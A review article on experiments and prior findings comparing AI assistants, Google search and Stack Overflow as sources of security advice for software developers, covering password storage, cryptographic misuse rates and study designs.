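# Comparing AI assistants with search engines and Q&amp;A sites as sources of security advice: experimental designs and prior findings

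## What it means to treat one source of security advice differently from another

Software developers look up much of what they write, and some of what they find determines whether the finished program is secure. For example, a developer adding user accounts to a website has to store the users' passwords. They can ask a chatbot, search Google, or read a thread on Stack Overflow, a Q&A site where programmers post questions, answer them, and vote on the answers. Any text or code they consult is security advice if it affects the security of the result, even if they weren't thinking about security when they looked for it.

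Researchers have compared sources of security advice for about ten years. The newest sources are AI assistants, language-model tools that answer questions or write code. They include chatbots, code completion in the editor, and agents that edit files on their own. In *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 software professionals and found that about half used AI assistants where they had previously used search engines and sites like Stack Overflow. They wrote that it was unclear how such people scrutinise AI suggestions compared with other imperfect advice. Finding out requires separating the quality of the advice from how people handle it, and the two are easy to confuse.

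### The password-storage task

Many of the experiments use password storage as their task. It is ordinary work, and mistakes are easy to recognise in the code.

The worst way to store passwords is as typed, because anyone who steals the database then has them all. The fix starts with a hash function, which turns a password into a fixed-length string and is practically impossible to reverse. The site stores only the hash. When a user logs in, the program hashes what they typed and compares the two hashes. A thief now has to guess likely passwords, hashing each one and checking for a match.

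A salt makes the guessing take more work. It is a random value, different for each user, that the program combines with the password before hashing and stores next to the hash. Without salts, two users who both chose "123456" would have the same hash, and one correct guess would open both accounts.

The hash function should also be slow. MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 are fast, which is useful for most other purposes but lets a thief with graphics cards test enormous numbers of password guesses. Password hashing schemes such as bcrypt repeat the work many times. At a setting of 10, bcrypt runs 2^10 = 1,024 rounds, and each step up doubles the number. Argon2 also needs a lot of memory for every guess, which removes much of the advantage of cheap parallel hardware. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's standard for logins, require both a salt and a scheme that lets the amount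 of work per guess be adjusted.

Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, turned these rules into a security score out of seven. A submission earned one point each for hashing, for salting, for a hash of at least 160 bits, for enough rounds, for a function that uses a lot of memory, such as Argon2, for a random salt, and for a salt of at least 32 bits. Six points counted as secure, and bcrypt with the default settings of Spring, a popular Java framework, earned six. Bare MD5 earned one. The score does not depend on whether the code works, and one participant got six points for code whose storage did not work. A solution counted as functional if it did what the task asked, whatever its security.

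By current standards those marks look generous. *Best practices for SASL password hashing and storage* (Whited, 2026), a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, recommends Argon2 for all new systems and accepts bcrypt only in old ones. For PBKDF2, another slow scheme, the draft sets a minimum of 600,000 rounds, whereas 10,000 were enough for full marks in 2017. An answer can therefore be right when someone posts it and wrong by the time someone else copies it, so the date on a piece of advice is very useful to readers when one is given.

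### What the developer sees

A Google results page has traditionally been a ranked list of links. Each link comes with a title, the site's name and a line or two of text, so a developer can tell official documentation from a stranger's blog before opening either. The developer can also open several pages and compare them. The ranking is another cue, though a highly ranked page can still contain insecure code.

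Google now also puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the links. In August, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* that Google expands these summaries for some queries, pushing the ordinary results down the page. Google's separate chat-like search, AI Mode, made up 6.8% of searches in one analytics firm's October data, according to Goodwin (2026) in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*. An experimenter who sends participants to an ordinary Google page today is therefore probably sending some of them to an AI assistant too. This would contaminate the experiment, because participants in one condition would be using a source that belongs to another.

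A Stack Overflow thread has the richest set of cues. Competing answers appear on the same page, each with a date, a score from readers' votes and the author's reputation points, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Other users comment underneath, sometimes to warn that the code is unsafe. Developers do rely on these cues. One of Naiakshina's participants chose bcrypt because forums called it secure and it had many votes, which led to a good result in that case. But votes mostly come from people whose problem went away, so insecure code can collect many votes if it makes an error message disappear.

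Studies disagree on how much votes influence readers. In *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow*, Figl, Kirchner and colleagues (2025) showed 91 people imitation threads with three answers each. Neither an answer's position nor the presence of scores (10, 3 and 0) significantly affected how helpful people found it, but explanatory comments in the code clearly did. An earlier experiment by van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found that surface features such as the score did influence which snippet developers picked, whether or not it was secure. The 2025 study measured helpfulness ratings rather than choices, and Figl and colleagues also suggest that with only three answers, people had time to read everything and didn't need shortcuts. None of their threads concerned security, where readers may well be unable to judge the code and have little but the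 votes to go on.

An AI assistant gives one answer, fitted to the question. It can use the developer's own variable names and framework, and the developer can ask a follow-up. The answer comes without votes, competing answers or comments from other people, such as a warning that MD5 is unsuitable for the task, and often without a date. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) cites interview research that faulted GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, for not displaying its confidence in a suggestion or whether other developers had accepted it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) similarly faults coding assistants for not explaining their security-relevant choices, which leaves developers to rely on rules of thumb. Links to web pages restore some of this missing context, and Li reported in *Google AI Mode and AI Overview updates work to elevate links*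 (2026) that Google is making them more prominent in its AI answers. With an agent, the developer may see the advice only as finished code in the project.

Early evidence on whether fluent, friendly prose makes people less cautious is limited and mixed. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) compared answers from that year's ChatGPT with human answers to the same Stack Overflow questions and found ChatGPT's more positive in tone. The 12 people who rated a sample of the answers still judged the human ones more correct, with an average score of 4.41 against 3.21 for ChatGPT's.

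### Access, content and source effects

Suppose that developers with a chatbot write more secure password code than developers with Stack Overflow. The access effect is the whole difference. The content effect is any part of it that arises because the advice differed, for example because the chatbot recommended Argon2 while the thread recommended MD5. The source effect is the difference that remains when the advice is identical and only its origin, or its apparent origin, differs. Saying that developers treat AI suggestions differently from older sources means that there is a source effect.

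A small formula keeps these apart. Let s be the share of a source's advice that is secure, a the chance that a developer writes secure code after secure advice, and b the chance that they do so after insecure advice. Then

P(secure code) = s·a + (1−s)·b

The formula assumes, for simplicity, that each developer gets one piece of advice, either secure or insecure, but it still shows what comparing only the results can hide. Suppose one source gives secure advice 80% of the time, and developers trust it, so they rarely catch its errors (s = 0.8, a = 0.9, b = 0.1). The proportion of secure submissions is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Suppose a second source is right only half the time, but developers read it warily and repair half of the bad advice (s = 0.5, a = 0.9, b = 0.5). The proportion is then 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. An experiment that counted only secure submissions would find the two sources nearly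 equal, and would need many participants to detect any difference. It would miss that the first source gives much better advice and that a much larger share of its insecure advice ends up in submissions.

We can split the four-point gap into a content effect and a source effect if we assume that the bad advice is equally bad in both sources, so that the gap in b comes from the origin alone. Users of source two start at 0.70. If they got the better advice of source one but kept their wary habits, they would reach 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, a content effect of plus 12 points. If they then trusted the advice as users of source one do, they would fall to 0.74, a source effect of minus 8. If the habits change first, however, users fall from 0.70 to 0.50 and then rise to 0.74, which gives a source effect of minus 20 and a content effect of plus 24. Neither split is the correct one, because the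 effect of carelessness depends on how much of the advice is bad. A source effect measured with one mix of good and bad advice will therefore not carry over unchanged to another, and it is safer to report a and b separately.

The assumption that the advice is equally bad also matters. If b is lower for chatbots than for Stack Overflow in some natural comparison, developers may be less careful with chatbots, or the chatbots' mistakes may be harder to see. Many readers who would reject MD5 would not notice an iteration count that is ten times too small. If the mistakes are harder to see, the difference belongs to the content effect. A low b for one source therefore proves little by itself. *From Preventive to Reactive* describes an experiment in which developers frequently trusted insecure AI suggestions, including MD5 hashing. Without a second group reading the same advice on Stack Overflow,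 one cannot tell whether developers would have trusted it there as well.

Uptake is whether, and how far, a developer puts the advice into the code they submit. Appropriate reliance means taking up the secure advice and rejecting or repairing the rest, so that a and b are both high. A developer who takes up all the advice will have a high a and a low b. One who ignores it all falls back on what they already knew, whatever the advice was, so distrust is not a goal in itself either.

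There is some reason to expect a source effect. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about reviewing pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Nearly 65% said they start with less trust in a change when an AI wrote it. But these answers are self-reported and concern reviewing other people's changes rather than looking something up. Rahman and colleagues also review experiments that varied only the authorship information, and these had mixed results.

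### How experiments on developers work

Developers who choose chatbots may differ from those who choose Stack Overflow in skill, experience or how much they care about security, so comparing the two groups would not isolate even the access effect. Researchers address this by assigning sources at random, which balances such differences across the groups on average. Any imbalance left by chance tends to shrink as the groups grow.

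In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one condition. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017), for example, assigned each Android developer either to use a single kind of source or to choose freely. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees several conditions, and researchers compare people with themselves. This design needs fewer participants because it removes differences in skill between them. But participants carry what they learn from one condition into the next, so someone who has just read about bcrypt on Google still knows about it when they turn to the chatbot. Researchers can reduce this effect by switching tasks and varying the order, but participants who work out that the study is about security will still know that in later conditions.

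Some studies combine within-subjects and between-subjects factors. Figl and colleagues showed every participant imitation threads with all three positions and all three styles of code comment, so those factors were within-subjects. Each participant saw the threads either with scores or without them, so the presence of scores was a between-subjects factor.

It matters a lot whether participants work out what a study is about, because programmers usually treat security as secondary to getting the code to work. Naiakshina and colleagues gave 20 computer science students a full working day to write the registration code for a social network. Half were explicitly asked to store the passwords securely, and four of those ten reached a security score of six points. The other half believed that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks, and none of them stored the passwords securely. The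 study was small, and all its students came from one university. In an earlier pilot, some participants who had not been asked for secure storage read questions about it in the closing survey, then went back to their code and added it, which suggests that ability was not the only obstacle.

The same habit shapes how people search. In Acar and colleagues' survey of Android developers, most of those who had looked up encryption or certificates said they searched much as they would for any other programming problem. Developers who search this way take votes, rank and fluent prose as signs that the code will run. An experiment that tells participants to be careful about security may therefore measure a and b for a kind of developer who is rare outside the laboratory.

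Different kinds of studies inform different parts of the formula. Measurements of the advice itself estimate s, while experiments that assign developers to a source, or that give or withhold an AI assistant, measure the access effect. Experiments that hold the advice constant or change only its label come closest to estimating a and b. Surveys and interviews record what developers believe they do.

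## How secure the advice is on Stack Overflow, in Google results and from AI assistants

Researchers estimate s, the share of a source's advice that is secure, by judging each item in a sample of that advice. The result depends heavily on what the sample includes and how strictly they judge it. For Stack Overflow alone, published estimates of the insecure share range from 30% to 77%.

Most of these studies looked at cryptography in Java, so two tasks besides password storage keep coming up. A program that encrypts data with AES, the standard cipher, needs a secret key that nobody can guess. It often also needs an initialisation vector, a random value that makes the same text encrypt differently each time. Developers often write the key directly in the source code, where anyone with a copy of the program can find it. Another common mistake is using ECB mode, which encrypts identical blocks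 of text identically and so leaves patterns visible.

A program that opens an encrypted connection with TLS, the protocol behind https addresses, has to check the server's certificate to make sure it is talking to the right server. If the check fails, the connection fails with an error. A popular "fix" gets rid of the error by replacing the check with code that accepts every certificate, which lets an attacker on the network pose as the server.

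### Stack Overflow answers

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, took every Android-related post on the site as of March 2016 and kept the 3,834 distinct code snippets that called a security library. Reviewers labelled the 1,360 snippets from answers by hand. The researchers used these labels to train a classifier to recognise insecure snippets from the words in their code. It classified 30% of the full set as insecure. In its best test run, it identified 65 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged 7 secure ones.

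That 30% is probably too low for security advice. The reviewers found 342 of their 1,360 snippets irrelevant to security, and these counted as secure. Leaving them out raises the insecure share of the hand-labelled answers from 31% to 41%. The reviewers also rated a snippet secure if its security depended on something the developer would fill in, such as the key size.

Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, got a similar figure with a different method. They started with 25,855 Java snippets that seemed to use security libraries, which was too many to read, so they kept only code that appeared at least twice in nearly the same form. Hand labelling left 1,429 security-related answers, of which 644 (45%) were insecure. The duplicated code appeared in posts with more views than the rest, so the sample leans towards code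 that developers come across and can't show what share of answers is insecure across the whole site.

Insecure code appeared in 70% of the TLS answers, 46% of those on encryption with a single shared key, and 29% of those on hashing. The hashing figure doesn't show that the advice on password storage is secure. Under Chen's rules, a password hash fails if it uses MD5 or SHA-1, but it doesn't need a salt or a slow function, so a bare SHA-256 hash would pass. For encryption keys made from passwords, the rules require only 1,000 rounds. By current standards, more than 45% of these answers would probably fail.

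Chen and colleagues also checked whether votes and acceptance point readers to secure answers. Insecure answers had a higher average score than secure ones (14 against 5), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.97), and a few very popular answers probably pulled the average up. Votes were therefore not a reliable sign that an answer was either secure or insecure. Acceptance by the person who asked was no better a guide, since 45% of accepted answers were insecure, the same as in the whole sample.

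Reputation was a slightly better guide to security. Users with at least 20,000 points (the site's "trusted users") wrote 208 of the answers, and 71 of those (34%) were insecure. Chen and colleagues conclude that readers cannot rely on reputation, and that rate supports them. But the same counts imply that 47% of other users' answers were insecure, so a high reputation is still some indication that an answer is secure.

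Comments could in principle warn a reader who has found insecure code. In Chen's largest group of insecure duplicates, 32 answers repeated much the same code for accepting any certificate. One answer warned against using the code in production, and six had a comment about the vulnerability. The other 25 had neither. Askers had accepted 13 of the 32 answers.

### From the site into apps

Fischer's team also looked for the snippets in 1.3 million free Android apps, searching for code with the same constants and security calls as a Stack Overflow snippet and nearly the same structure. They found such code in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet.

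These numbers may overstate how much insecure code was copied from Stack Overflow. A single snippet, which accepts any certificate, accounts for 180,388 of the 196,403 apps with an insecure match. Its methods are empty, so Fischer and colleagues had no structure to compare and matched it by its method names, which Java fixes. Any app that switched off certificate checks in this way would therefore match, whether its developer copied the code from Stack Overflow, took it from a blog or typed it from memory. The other insecure snippets turned up in 43,941 apps, or 3.4%, which is a more reliable figure for copying. Even for these snippets, as Fischer and colleagues acknowledge, a match does not prove where the code came from.

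Warnings on Stack Overflow did not stop people from copying insecure snippets. The most widespread snippet had warnings attached, and insecure snippets with warnings generally turned up in more apps than those without. This does not show that warnings encourage copying, since popular snippets attract both more copying and more comments.

Findings about Stack Overflow can also become outdated. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) repeated six earlier security studies on newer data from the site and got significantly different results for four of them. For example, the proportion of vulnerable C and C++ snippets had grown. They got similar results for the two studies of Java cryptography, including the 2017 one. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that few visitors know enough to spot and fix such mistakes.

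Edits can also come too late for people who have already copied the code. Jallow and Bugiel describe a C snippet from January 2013 with three known weaknesses. It was still unchanged in December 2018, but by July 2020 someone had fixed two of them. Anyone who copied the snippet before the fix still has all three, unless they later checked for updates. Earlier research that Jallow and Bugiel cite found that developers who don't track such updates miss security fixes.

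### Google results

Many developers reach these threads through Google, so its results determine which ones they see. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021), in *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security*, asked 192 developers recruited through GitHub to search for help with three parts of AES encryption: setting up the cipher, the initialisation vector and the key. At this stage, the developers supplied realistic searches and wrote no code. Their 274 different searches returned 3,800 top-ten results.

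To rate the results, the researchers used an existing dataset with security labels for Stack Overflow code on these three tasks. They called a page insecure if its top answer contained insecure code, and secure otherwise. They did not rate pages from other sites or Stack Overflow pages outside the dataset. They searched with a version of Google made for embedding in websites, without ads or personalised results.

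The paper's main result is a chance of at least 22.8% that one of the top three search results leads to insecure code, compared with 9.2% for secure code. The 22.8% is a minimum because the unrated pages could also be insecure. The paper's calculations match the chance of exactly one insecure result, so the chance of one or more is closer to 25%. For the whole first page, the chance was 54%.

These percentages give the chance of meeting insecure code somewhere in a list, which grows with the length of the list, so they are not estimates of s. About 7% of top-ten results were insecure, 3% were secure, and 90% had no rating, so s was about 0.3 among the rated pages. For the results page as a whole, s could be almost anything, because the unrated 90% includes both official documentation and strangers' blogs.

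Google's ranking seems to have made insecure advice more prominent. In the dataset, 55% of the pages on these tasks were insecure, compared with about 70% of the rated pages in Google's top ten. One reason may be that Google's order closely followed Stack Overflow's votes. On a scale where 1 means that the order of the results exactly matches the votes for each page's top answer, Google scored 0.89. Developers may therefore mistake a high rank and a high vote count for independent recommendations, although the two largely overlap.

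Developers made 79% of their clicks on the top three search results, including 33% each on the first and second. Stack Overflow got 32% of all clicks, the official Java documentation 26% and the Android documentation 10%. On average, participants made 1.3 searches and one click per task.

### Changing the ranking

Fischer and colleagues then built a search engine that ranked secure pages higher. Many secure examples are incomplete, so promoting every page without a known flaw would not have helped much. A snippet may show how to encrypt text with a key but not how to generate it, so the developer has to search again and may find an insecure example. The researchers therefore grouped similar pieces of secure code by computer, read one example from each group, and marked the groups that showed the whole procedure as best practice. Pages with best-practice code got the largest boost, other secure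 pages a small one, and insecure pages the largest penalty. When the researchers replayed the 274 searches, the chance of an insecure result in the top three fell to nearly zero.

To test whether this changed the code people wrote, they recruited 218 more developers and randomly assigned them to ordinary Google or the new ranking. Each participant wrote short Java programs for the three encryption tasks in a browser. Of the rated pages that participants opened, 84% were insecure in the ordinary Google group, compared with about a third in the group using the new ranking.

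The code changed much less, and on average the group with the new ranking did not submit significantly more secure solutions. However, Fischer and colleagues found that the benefit grew with the number of searches (p < 0.05). Among people who searched more than the median, those with the new ranking solved about 1.9 of the three tasks securely, against about 1.6 with ordinary Google. This is weaker evidence than a difference between the whole groups would have been. The researchers assigned the ranking at random, but participants chose how much to search, and those who search a lot may differ in other ways.

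The experiment is still unusually informative because both groups used what looked like the same source and only the quality of its advice differed, so it comes close to changing s alone. In the formula from the previous section, the proportion of secure code rises by (a − b) times the increase in s. The secure share of the rated results that participants saw rose from 31% to 83%, while the share of secure solutions among the frequent searchers rose from about 53% to 63%. Dividing the second increase by the first gives a − b of roughly 0.2.

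A very large improvement in the advice therefore led to only a modest improvement in the code. This is a rough estimate from a subgroup, and participants could have opened another search engine in a new tab. Most of the results also had no rating, so the overall quality of what people read changed by less than these numbers, and the true a − b may be larger.

All of this describes Google's list of links before Google added AI-written summaries above it. A summary has its own s, which the 2021 figures don't measure.

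### The same questions put to ChatGPT

A fair comparison between an AI assistant and Stack Overflow requires both to answer the same questions. In *Just another copy and paste?*, Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024) took the Stack Overflow answers that Chen's team had collected and sent the original questions to ChatGPT, using the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They added only a request for Java code that would compile. They then ran both sets of code through CodeQL, a static analyser that checks code for known flaws without running it.

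ChatGPT's code had 248 findings and Stack Overflow's had 302. Hamer and colleagues report this as a significant difference (p = 0.02), but the test treats every finding as independent, although one bad snippet can produce many. One Stack Overflow snippet had 24. When they compared the snippets pair by pair, the difference was not significant (p = 0.25). Slightly more of ChatGPT's snippets had at least one finding, 87 of 108 against 83, and that difference was not significant either. The fair reading is a draw. (The paper's conclusion has ChatGPT producing more vulnerabilities, the reverse of its own count.)

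The two sources made different mistakes. ChatGPT wrote passwords or keys into the code more often, with 36 findings against Stack Overflow's 20. Stack Overflow's code misused random number generators 16 times, while ChatGPT's never did. Only a quarter of the distinct weaknesses appeared in both members of a pair. A password written into the code may be easier to notice than a badly seeded random number generator.

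### What a static analyser misses

CodeQL needs Java code that compiles, and most code on Stack Overflow doesn't compile. Hamer and colleagues extracted 3,739 snippets and ended up with 108 pairs. Their sample leaves out the fragments of a few lines that make up much of the site and keeps complete programs, which may be more secure or less secure than the rest.

The CodeQL checks used in the study also cover code quality, so some of the "vulnerabilities" were comparisons that are always true or code that never runs. This helps explain why CodeQL flagged 77% of the Stack Overflow snippets, whereas Chen's team had manually labelled 45% of the answers in the larger source dataset as insecure.

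Other analysers report too few problems. CryptoGuard, which looks for misuse of cryptography in Java, had 100% precision and 49% recall on one benchmark, meaning that everything it reported was a real misuse but it missed about half of the misuses. If an analyser misses half of the insecure programs in a sample, a true rate of 60% shows up as 30%. These omissions can also distort a comparison between two sources if one is more prone to the kind of mistake the tool misses.

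An analyser also checks only the code, so its results don't account for a comment warning against using a Stack Overflow answer, a chatbot's instruction to replace the example key before going live, or what the developer will fill in later. Researchers who want a trustworthy rate therefore have people review the code as well.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.5

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*, wrote 48 programming tasks for five Java security APIs, the ready-made functions that a program calls for jobs such as encryption or login. The prompts described the job without asking for security, because ordinary developers usually don't ask for it. In September 2023 the researchers gave each task to GPT-4 thirty times, then checked the programs for misuse with CryptoGuard and manual review. Of the programs that compiled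 and used the intended API, about 70% contained at least one misuse, and for 23 tasks every such program did.

That figure probably overstates the danger in some cases. The researchers excluded programs that did not use the intended API, including about 60% of the otherwise valid programs for checking certificates. Java checks certificates properly by default, and custom checks often weaken that protection, so some of the excluded programs may have been the safe ones.

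Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, reused Mousavi's 36 tasks on cryptography and TLS and again asked for thirty programs per task. They tested the April 2026 version of GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Of its valid programs, 36.6% contained a misuse, compared with roughly 66% for GPT-4 on the same two groups of tasks, calculated from Mousavi's results. The comparison is not exact, because Lu and colleagues added instructions about the format of the program and one person did all the manual review.

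GPT-5.5 made no mistakes in digital signatures, random numbers or public-key encryption. Its remaining mistakes were concentrated in storing keys and credentials, deriving keys from passwords, and opening TLS connections. In these tasks, a program can work even if it uses a fixed salt or too few rounds. The test format may also cause some misuses. Lu and colleagues wanted a complete program in one file that could test itself. Such a program needs a password from somewhere, so a model may write one into the code.

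Asking for secure code reduced misuse much more with GPT-5.5 than with Llama 3.3, an older model whose weights anyone can download. When Lu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to act as a senior engineer, always write secure and modern code, and avoid outdated algorithms, its misuse rate fell by 18.9 percentage points, to about 18%. With the same instruction, Llama 3.3's rate fell by only 5.2 points, from 58.5%.

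Giving the models reference material first also helped. Lu and colleagues built a collection of official documentation, secure code examples and descriptions of common mistakes, and used software to pick five relevant passages for each task. This reduced GPT-5.5's misuse rate to between 6% and 14%, depending on the search method. When the passages came only from the descriptions of mistakes, the researchers found no misuse in 1,016 programs. But those descriptions came from the same list they used for grading, so the passages may have given the models some of the grading criteria in advance.

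An assistant that searches the web before it answers does something similar with what it finds, so part of its answer comes from other sources. The passages in this experiment had fewer flaws than most of the web, because the researchers had screened the code examples for known ones.

These results may also understate the security of the code developers get today. Lu and colleagues switched off GPT-5.5's step-by-step reasoning and used its first attempt. A coding agent can run, test and revise its program, which may remove some of the mistakes, though code can work even if the salt isn't random.

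### Warnings about the developer's own code

Developers often paste in insecure code and ask about something else. In *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI assistants point out the vulnerability as well as answering the question. They used CodeQL to find Stack Overflow questions that contained vulnerable Python or JavaScript code but didn't mention security, and gave 300 of these questions to GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.

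For half of the questions, Stack Overflow users had pointed out the security problem in an answer or comment. On these, GPT-4 gave a warning 40% of the time, Llama 28% and Claude 22%. For the other half, nobody on the site had mentioned the problem, and the researchers also rewrote the code so that the models would be less likely to recognise it from training. The models gave a warning on only 12% to 17% of these questions.

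Sajadi and colleagues attribute much of the gap to memory, because the models had probably already seen the first set of threads, including the warnings. That is plausible, but problems that no reader pointed out may also be harder to see or less serious, and the rewriting added dead code and meaningless variable names that could confuse anyone.

Asking about security led to more warnings here too. The researchers took 50 questions on which no model had given a warning and added "Address security vulnerabilities" to the end. GPT-4 then warned about 19 of the 25 from the first half, but only 6 of the 25 from the second half. When they pasted in CodeQL's description of the flaw instead, it addressed the flaw in 24 and 20 cases, respectively. In four of these 50 cases, it discussed the security problem without answering the question. All the code in the study was vulnerable, so the study could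 not measure how often such a request produces false alarms about secure code.

All three models date from 2024. Misuse has fallen since then, which suggests that newer models may also warn more often. Lu and colleagues did not test this, however, and writing secure code is a different skill from noticing a flaw in someone else's.

### Comparing the figures

| Study | Advice sampled | Judged by | Share insecure |
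|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues (2017) | Android snippets on Stack Overflow | Trained classifier | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues | Duplicated Java answers on Stack Overflow | People | 45% |
| Fischer and colleagues (2021) | Rated Stack Overflow pages in Google's top ten | Labelled dataset | about 70% |
| Hamer and colleagues | Stack Overflow snippets that compile | CodeQL | 77% |
| Hamer and colleagues | GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions | CodeQL | 81% |
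| Mousavi and colleagues | GPT-4's programs, 2023 | CryptoGuard and people | about 70% |
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-5.5's programs, 2026 | CryptoGuard and people | 37%, or 18% with a request for security |

The last column doesn't reliably rank the sources, because the rows for Stack Overflow differ from each other by more than the rows for the models do, and only Hamer's two rows compare sources on the same questions with the same detector. If someone repeated Hamer's comparison, a current model would probably do better than Stack Overflow, because misuse has fallen so far since GPT-4. The size of the gap for password storage is unknown, since storing credentials is one of the tasks on which GPT-5.5 still does poorly.

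Even a perfect measurement of this kind would give only s. Apart from the re-ranking experiment, none of these studies observed what developers do with the advice, so they cannot provide estimates of a and b, the chances that someone writes secure code after good and after bad advice.

A further difficulty with AI assistants is that the security of their advice depends on the prompt. Everyone who opens a Stack Overflow thread sees the same answers, but a chatbot writes a new one each time. Mousavi and colleagues found that swapping words for synonyms made little difference, but in Lu's tests, asking for security halved the misuse rate. Researchers typically prompt with a tidy description of one task, whereas a developer may paste in half a file and an error message, mention an old library the project must keep, and ask three follow-up questions.

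Sajadi and colleagues found 102 technical conversations that discussed security among 3,794 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared publicly by October 2023. ChatGPT raised the subject first in 69 of them, more often with a general reminder than with specific advice. The user took it up in 14 of those 69.

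## Experiments that assign each developer to one source

Researchers can study what developers do with advice by giving each developer a single source, setting everyone the same tasks, and comparing the code they write. This design measures the access effect, which may also reflect how quickly developers can find something usable in each source.

The best-known experiment of this kind is older than today's AI assistants. Acar and colleagues published it in 2016, in *You Get Where You're Looking for*, and described it again in a magazine article a year later. They assigned one group each to Stack Overflow, Android's official documentation and books, and let a fourth group choose freely.

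### Where Android developers looked for help

The researchers first emailed a survey to a random sample of 50,000 developers listed in Google Play, Android's app store, and 295 completed it between April and October 2015. The survey covered encrypted connections, encrypted storage, and permissions, which are the rights an app must request before it can, for example, make phone calls. About half of the respondents (144) had apps that used encrypted connections, and 74 had stored encrypted content.

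For each subject, at least three-quarters of the developers concerned had looked something up. Search engines and Stack Overflow were popular for all three subjects. Developers used official documentation more than either of these only for permissions, where 41% of those who had looked the subject up used it, compared with 30% for search engines and 29% for Stack Overflow. Acar and colleagues suggest that this is because permissions are specific to Android, so developers expect the official documentation to cover them.

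Fewer than 1% of the people emailed completed the survey, so these percentages may not hold for Android developers in general. They did give the researchers a reason to choose Stack Overflow and the documentation as sources to compare.

### Design of the laboratory experiment

Fifty-four people took part, in and around Washington, D.C., and in two German university towns. They had all taken an Android course or had at least a year's experience, and had answered at least three of five basic Android questions correctly. Most (89%) were students, and eight worked as Android programmers.

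Each participant received an unfinished app for tracking how much time its users spend at home, at work and elsewhere. They had four tasks to do in random order, with 20 to 30 minutes for each. The researchers set up the app so that failing one task didn't affect the others. Every task had at least one secure and one insecure solution that worked:

| Task | A secure solution | An insecure solution |
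|---|---|---|
| Switch to an encrypted connection although the server's certificate carries the wrong name | Make an exception for this one name, or accept only this certificate | Accept any certificate |
| Let the same developer's other apps use part of this one | Require a matching developer signature | Open it to every app |
| Store the user's login name and password on the phone | Let only this app read them | Put them on the memory card, or in a file that other apps can read |
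| Make a button dial customer support | Use the dialling function that needs no permission | Use the calling function that needs an extra permission |

The Stack Overflow group could open only that site's questions and answers, and the documentation group could open only the official Android developer pages. The book group could use only two books, while the free-choice group could use those books and any website. The researchers assigned people to the groups in rotation, which works about as well as random assignment if arrival order is unrelated to skill.

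The introduction and instructions did not mention security, although participants might have guessed the topic from the tasks about certificates and passwords. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers recorded the searches and page visits of everyone outside the book group. In a closing interview, the researchers asked participants whether they had considered security during each task.

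Before the experiment, the researchers checked that every source contained a secure solution to each task, so no source made a secure solution impossible. But s, the secure share of the advice, could still differ between the sources. For example, someone on Stack Overflow might have had to get past several insecure answers to reach the secure one. The experiment therefore measures an access effect and cannot divide it into a content effect and a source effect.

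One of the two books in the book condition was a guide to Android security, while the other groups had general sources. The book group's results are therefore weak evidence of how developers would do with an ordinary programming book.

Two people independently classified each functional solution as secure or insecure and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not score the security of code that failed to compile or to complete the task.

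This simple scale gives the same weight to very different mistakes, such as requesting an unnecessary permission and accepting any certificate. The password task is also easier than the one a website's developer faces, because a password stored in readable form could pass as long as other apps couldn't access it.

Acar and colleagues compared the groups with a mixed-model regression. It estimates how the source changes the odds of a yes-or-no result, such as secure or insecure, while accounting for some developers doing better than others on every task. Without this adjustment, the analysis would treat four good solutions from one skilled developer as four independent pieces of evidence.

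### Working code and secure code

The Stack Overflow and book groups produced functional solutions most often, for 67% and 66% of their tasks, compared with 40% for the documentation group. The difference between the Stack Overflow and documentation groups was statistically significant (p = 0.015).

The groups ranked differently on security. Of the functional solutions, 18 of 21 (86%) were secure in the documentation group, 27 of 37 (73%) in the book group, 19 of 29 (66%) in the free-choice group and 18 of 35 (51%) in the Stack Overflow group. The Stack Overflow group did significantly worse than the documentation group (p = 0.005) and the book group (p = 0.01), but not the free-choice group (p = 0.07). These figures are the basis for the well-known conclusion that Stack Overflow helps people write code that works but is less secure.

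Professional experience made little difference. The 14 participants who worked or had recently worked as programmers completed an average of 2.8 of the four tasks, compared with 2.1 for the others. On average, 69% of the professionals' functional solutions were secure, compared with 66% for the others. The professionals were unevenly split between groups, with only two in the documentation group and five in the free-choice group, but the differences are so small that this can't explain much of the result.

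The groups also seem to have considered security about equally often. Participants mentioned it aloud during only 21% of the tasks but said in interviews that they had considered it in 60%. Neither figure differed significantly between the groups. This is some evidence that Stack Overflow did not make people less careful, and it makes the content of the advice a likelier explanation. However, with 13 or 14 people per group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

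### Recounting the result over all tasks

The security percentages leave out every task that a participant failed to complete, and the documentation group failed far more often than the others. The share of all assigned tasks that ended in code both functional and secure is

P(functional and secure) = P(functional) × P(secure, if functional)

For Stack Overflow this gives 0.67 × 0.51 ≈ 0.34, and for the documentation 0.40 × 0.86 ≈ 0.34, so the gap disappears. Each group produced 18 functional and secure solutions. The documentation group had a higher percentage of secure solutions because only three of its functional solutions were insecure.

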